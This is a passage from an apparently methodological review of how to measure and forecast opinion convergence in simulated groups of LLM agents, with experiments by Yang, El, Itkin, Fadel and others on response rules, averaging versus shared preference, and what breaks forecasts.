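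It also helps to check whether the outcome could have occurred without the behaviour in question. Itkin gives the example of EconAgent, a simulated economy of LLM agents, which seemed to reproduce a known link between unemployment and economic output. Agents that decided by coin toss whether to work produced an even stronger link, because the program calculated output almost directly from the number of agents working.

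El and colleagues tested how accurately one can forecast the verdicts of agents that exchange short written reasons. They fitted a response rule, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly neighbours, to observed changes of verdict, then applied it to new questions. Their accuracy score gives switching and staying equal weight, so a rule that always predicts no change in the next round scores 50%. The fitted rule scored 75% to 86% for the next round. When it had to predict all eight rounds from the starting verdicts alone, it scored 61% to 77%, compared with 53% to 65% for a rule that assumes no agent ever switches. Information about the network sometimes improved the forecast only slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B agents on mathematics questions, the fitted rule scored 62.8% over the eight rounds and a mean-field version scored 61.2%.

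The rule did better at predicting how often each kind of group outcome occurred, with an average error of three to five percentage points. Identical groups often ended differently when El and colleagues reran them, so no forecast could have been right about every run, and a useful one gives the probability of each outcome instead.

### Why one neighbour is not enough

Testing an agent with a single neighbour takes less work than testing it with a group, but the result can be a very poor predictor of how the agent responds to a group, as experiments that Yang published in June 2026 show. Yang varied one neighbour's stated opinion between 0 and 100 and fitted a straight line to the agent's replies. The slope is 0 if the agent ignores the neighbour and 1 if it adopts the neighbour's opinion. The slope estimates were precise and hardly changed when Yang reworded the prompt. They were also nearly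 the same when the number came from an impersonal source, so the slope measures the agent's response to evidence in general, not only to other agents.

Yang also measured how far agents moved towards a group that argued in prose. The table sets both measures beside the final spreads in the six-agent debates described earlier:

| LLM | Response to one neighbour's number | Response to a group's arguments | Final spread of opinions in discussions |
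|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The first measure, the response to one neighbour, predicts the opposite of what happened, because the two LLMs that responded least were the only ones whose groups converged. The second measure, the response to a matched group, correctly separates those two from the rest. Over sixteen LLMs, including eleven open ones, it correlated with the final spread at r = −0.70, so groups of more responsive agents ended closer together. The rank correlation was −0.66 (p = 0.008), and random shuffling would rarely produce one so strong. The prediction can still fail, as it did for Mixtral 8x22B, whose agents responded strongly to a group but stayed divided in discussion.

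The network changed how far the responsive agents converged. On a ring, groups on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with a spread of about 35 points when each agent had two neighbours, and about 8 points when each had four. On every network Yang tried, groups on these two models still finished with a smaller spread than groups on the other three.

### Does this rule out averaging and bounded confidence?

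Yang argues that these results count against all additive rules, in which each neighbour contributes separately to a sum and a larger sum moves the agent further. If one neighbour at 80 raises an agent's opinion, five neighbours at 80 must raise it too, normally by at least as much. An additive rule therefore cannot produce an agent that responds to one neighbour but ignores a group that agrees with that neighbour. Yang also infers that, under such a rule, LLMs that respond more strongly to one neighbour should not respond more weakly to a group. Across fifteen LLMs, they tended to do so (rank correlation −0.48, p = 0.07), but Yang calls this result only suggestive.

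The comparison changes the format of the messages as well as the number of neighbours. When Yang used numbers in both cases, five neighbours had about three to four times the effect of one on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which is compatible with an additive rule. DeepSeek's agents are more informative, because a single written argument still moved them (a measured response of 0.27) but a group of written arguments hardly did.

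The argument does not rule out bounded confidence, although Yang includes it among the additive rules. The proof assumes that a neighbour's contribution never falls as its opinion rises, but a confidence bound violates this. With ε = 30, an agent at 50 moves up when its neighbour is at 80 but ignores one at 81. Such an agent could respond to a single neighbour with a similar opinion and ignore a distant group, which is the pattern the argument is supposed to exclude.

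### Averaging or a shared preference?

Yang's validity test puts a number on the comparison between a group's starting and final averages. Suppose each agent's next opinion gives weight s to its neighbours' opinions, weight r to the LLM's own answer v, and the remaining weight to the agent's starting opinion. If all agents are equally influential, the group's mean M settles where

M = sM + rv + (1 − s − r)M_0

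where M_0 is the starting mean. Solving for M gives

M = (1 − κ)M_0 + κv, with κ = r/(1 − s)

If the experimenter runs groups from several starting means and regresses the final mean on the starting mean, the slope is 1 − κ. A slope near 1 indicates averaging, while a slope near 0 means that the group ends near the LLM's answer wherever it starts. Influence between agents can amplify a weak preference. For example, with s = 0.6 and r = 0.1, κ is 0.25, so the group's mean moves a quarter of the way to the LLM's answer.

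Yang applied the test to four debatable claims, about remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food, and to two settled ones. The slopes for the debatable claims were near 1. The average shift from the starting mean to the final mean, on the scale from 0 to 100, was:

| LLM | Debatable claims | Vaccines are harmful | The Earth is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 to +1.0 | −6.5 | −18.4 |
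| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.0 to +1.5 | −28.3 | −46.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −26.6 | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.3 to 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The flat-Earth result could partly be due to the scale, because opinions can't fall below 0. Yang therefore used facts with answers nearer the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Groups on Qwen3.7-Max ended at the LLM's own answer whether they started at 15 or 90, so the slope of final average against starting average was 0.00. The slopes for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also near 0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash had slopes of 1.01, and their groups kept whatever average they started with, even when it was badly wrong.

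Yang uses these results to reinterpret the findings of Chuang and colleagues, who had attributed their agents' consensus in 2023 to a built-in tendency towards accuracy. But Yang tested LLMs from 2026, so the results cannot establish whether averaging or the LLM's own answer produced the original consensus.

A slope near 1 is ambiguous, because agents that ignore one another also preserve the starting mean. The experimenter also has to check that the agents' opinions moved closer together. The slope can also mislead when there are only two options. If populations that start at m = −0.8, −0.4, +0.4 and +0.8 all adopt their initial majority's verdict, the slope is 1.5, although no agent is averaging. In that case it is better to plot the final m against the starting m and look for where the winner changes.

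### How much independence does a group lose?

If a forecast predicts consensus, the experimenter may also want to know how much that agreement is worth as evidence. In November 2026, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured what interaction adds by pairing every discussion with a solo run. Twenty-five agents with assigned roles and opinions discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology for ten rounds. They ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. In the solo run, the same agents began with identical statements but then saw only their own previous replies. A separate LLM scored every statement from −1 to +1. The loss due to interaction is

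C = final variance in the solo run − final variance in the group run

If we code verdicts as +1 and −1, their variance is 1 − m², where m is their mean, so C is the group's m² minus the solo agents' m². For example, if agents split 70 to 30 alone and 95 to 5 together, m is 0.4 alone and 0.9 together, and C is 0.81 − 0.16 = 0.65.

C was positive in 98 of 108 discussions. Fully connected groups lost 86% of their variance in total, but solo agents also lost 44% on average, nearly all of it between the first two rounds. Without the solo runs, this loss would have looked like an effect of discussion. Some of it may come from the prompt, since only the first-round prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the assigned opinion.

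In 53 discussions, every agent with an opinion ended on the same side. Averaging can't explain this, because the balanced starting opinions had a neutral average. All 21 groups that reached full consensus ended at one extreme of the scale. Thirteen of the 25 agents had a confirmation-bias instruction, but the groups rarely stayed split into two opposed camps.

Variance measures independence only indirectly, because if copies of one LLM share a mistake from the start, variance can't fall much in either run. Between 62% and 69% of the groups' total fall in variance had happened by the second round, so Fadel and colleagues advise collecting each agent's judgement before it reads the others'.

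### What breaks a forecast

Changing the prompt can invalidate the measurement even if every agent still sees the same number of verdicts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, agents conformed more when the prompt said the majority belonged to their own group, and less when it said the majority belonged to another. When the majority was wrong, a correct answer from a member of the opposing group pushed agents further towards the wrong answer. A rule that only counts verdicts cannot produce that response. Telling the LLM to reason step by step weakened most of these effects, but a correct answer from the agent's own group still made it conform less to another group's wrong majority.

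Instructions to reason can also change a population's behaviour. Itkin fitted simple rules to DeepSeek's decisions in the simulated economy. The correlation between unemployment and inflation in the resulting populations was −0.43 when the LLM answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. More dramatic wording about inflation changed the correlation much more without reasoning (to +0.04) than with it (to −0.66).

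When agents exchange free-text arguments, knowing how they respond to counts is no longer enough to forecast the outcome. In Yang's experiments, replacing one neighbour's number with a written argument raised GPT-5.5's response from 0.18 to 0.35 and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.43 to 0.27. El and colleagues show that forecasts are still possible, but they fitted their rule to agents that were already exchanging messages.

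Agents with memory can respond differently even when they see the same neighbours. Itkin gave DeepSeek agents controlled histories of past encounters and found that these together carried 47% as much weight as the current encounter. The effect came from the last few encounters, so an experimenter could measure the response separately for each short history. This multiplies the number of prompts and soon becomes impractical for longer histories.

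A population that mixes LLMs is easy to forecast if agents see only verdicts, because each LLM then needs just one response curve. Suppose half the agents in the four-neighbour example have the steep response and half the shallow one, placed at random. The slope for the population is the average of 1.28 and 0.60, or 0.94, so a slight lead fades. A slight lead grows only if more than about 59% of agents have the steep response.

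When agents also read each other's explanations, the effect of an explanation can depend on which LLM wrote it. Laustsen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B was 17% to 79% less susceptible to other LLMs than to another copy of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 3.3 70B was 13% to 27% more susceptible. With two LLMs and four neighbours, each LLM can face 35 combinations of authors and verdicts, instead of the five possible with one LLM. One has to measure these combinations directly, because neither an LLM's size nor its consistency when alone reliably predicted its influence in a mixed pair.

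Providers can update a commercial LLM without changing its name. Partly for this reason, Yang repeated the measurements on open LLMs, since anyone can keep and rerun a fixed copy. For a commercial LLM, the experimenter should record the exact version and date and repeat the measurement shortly before the full runs. The repeat takes another 1,000 queries for each wording when agents have four neighbours.
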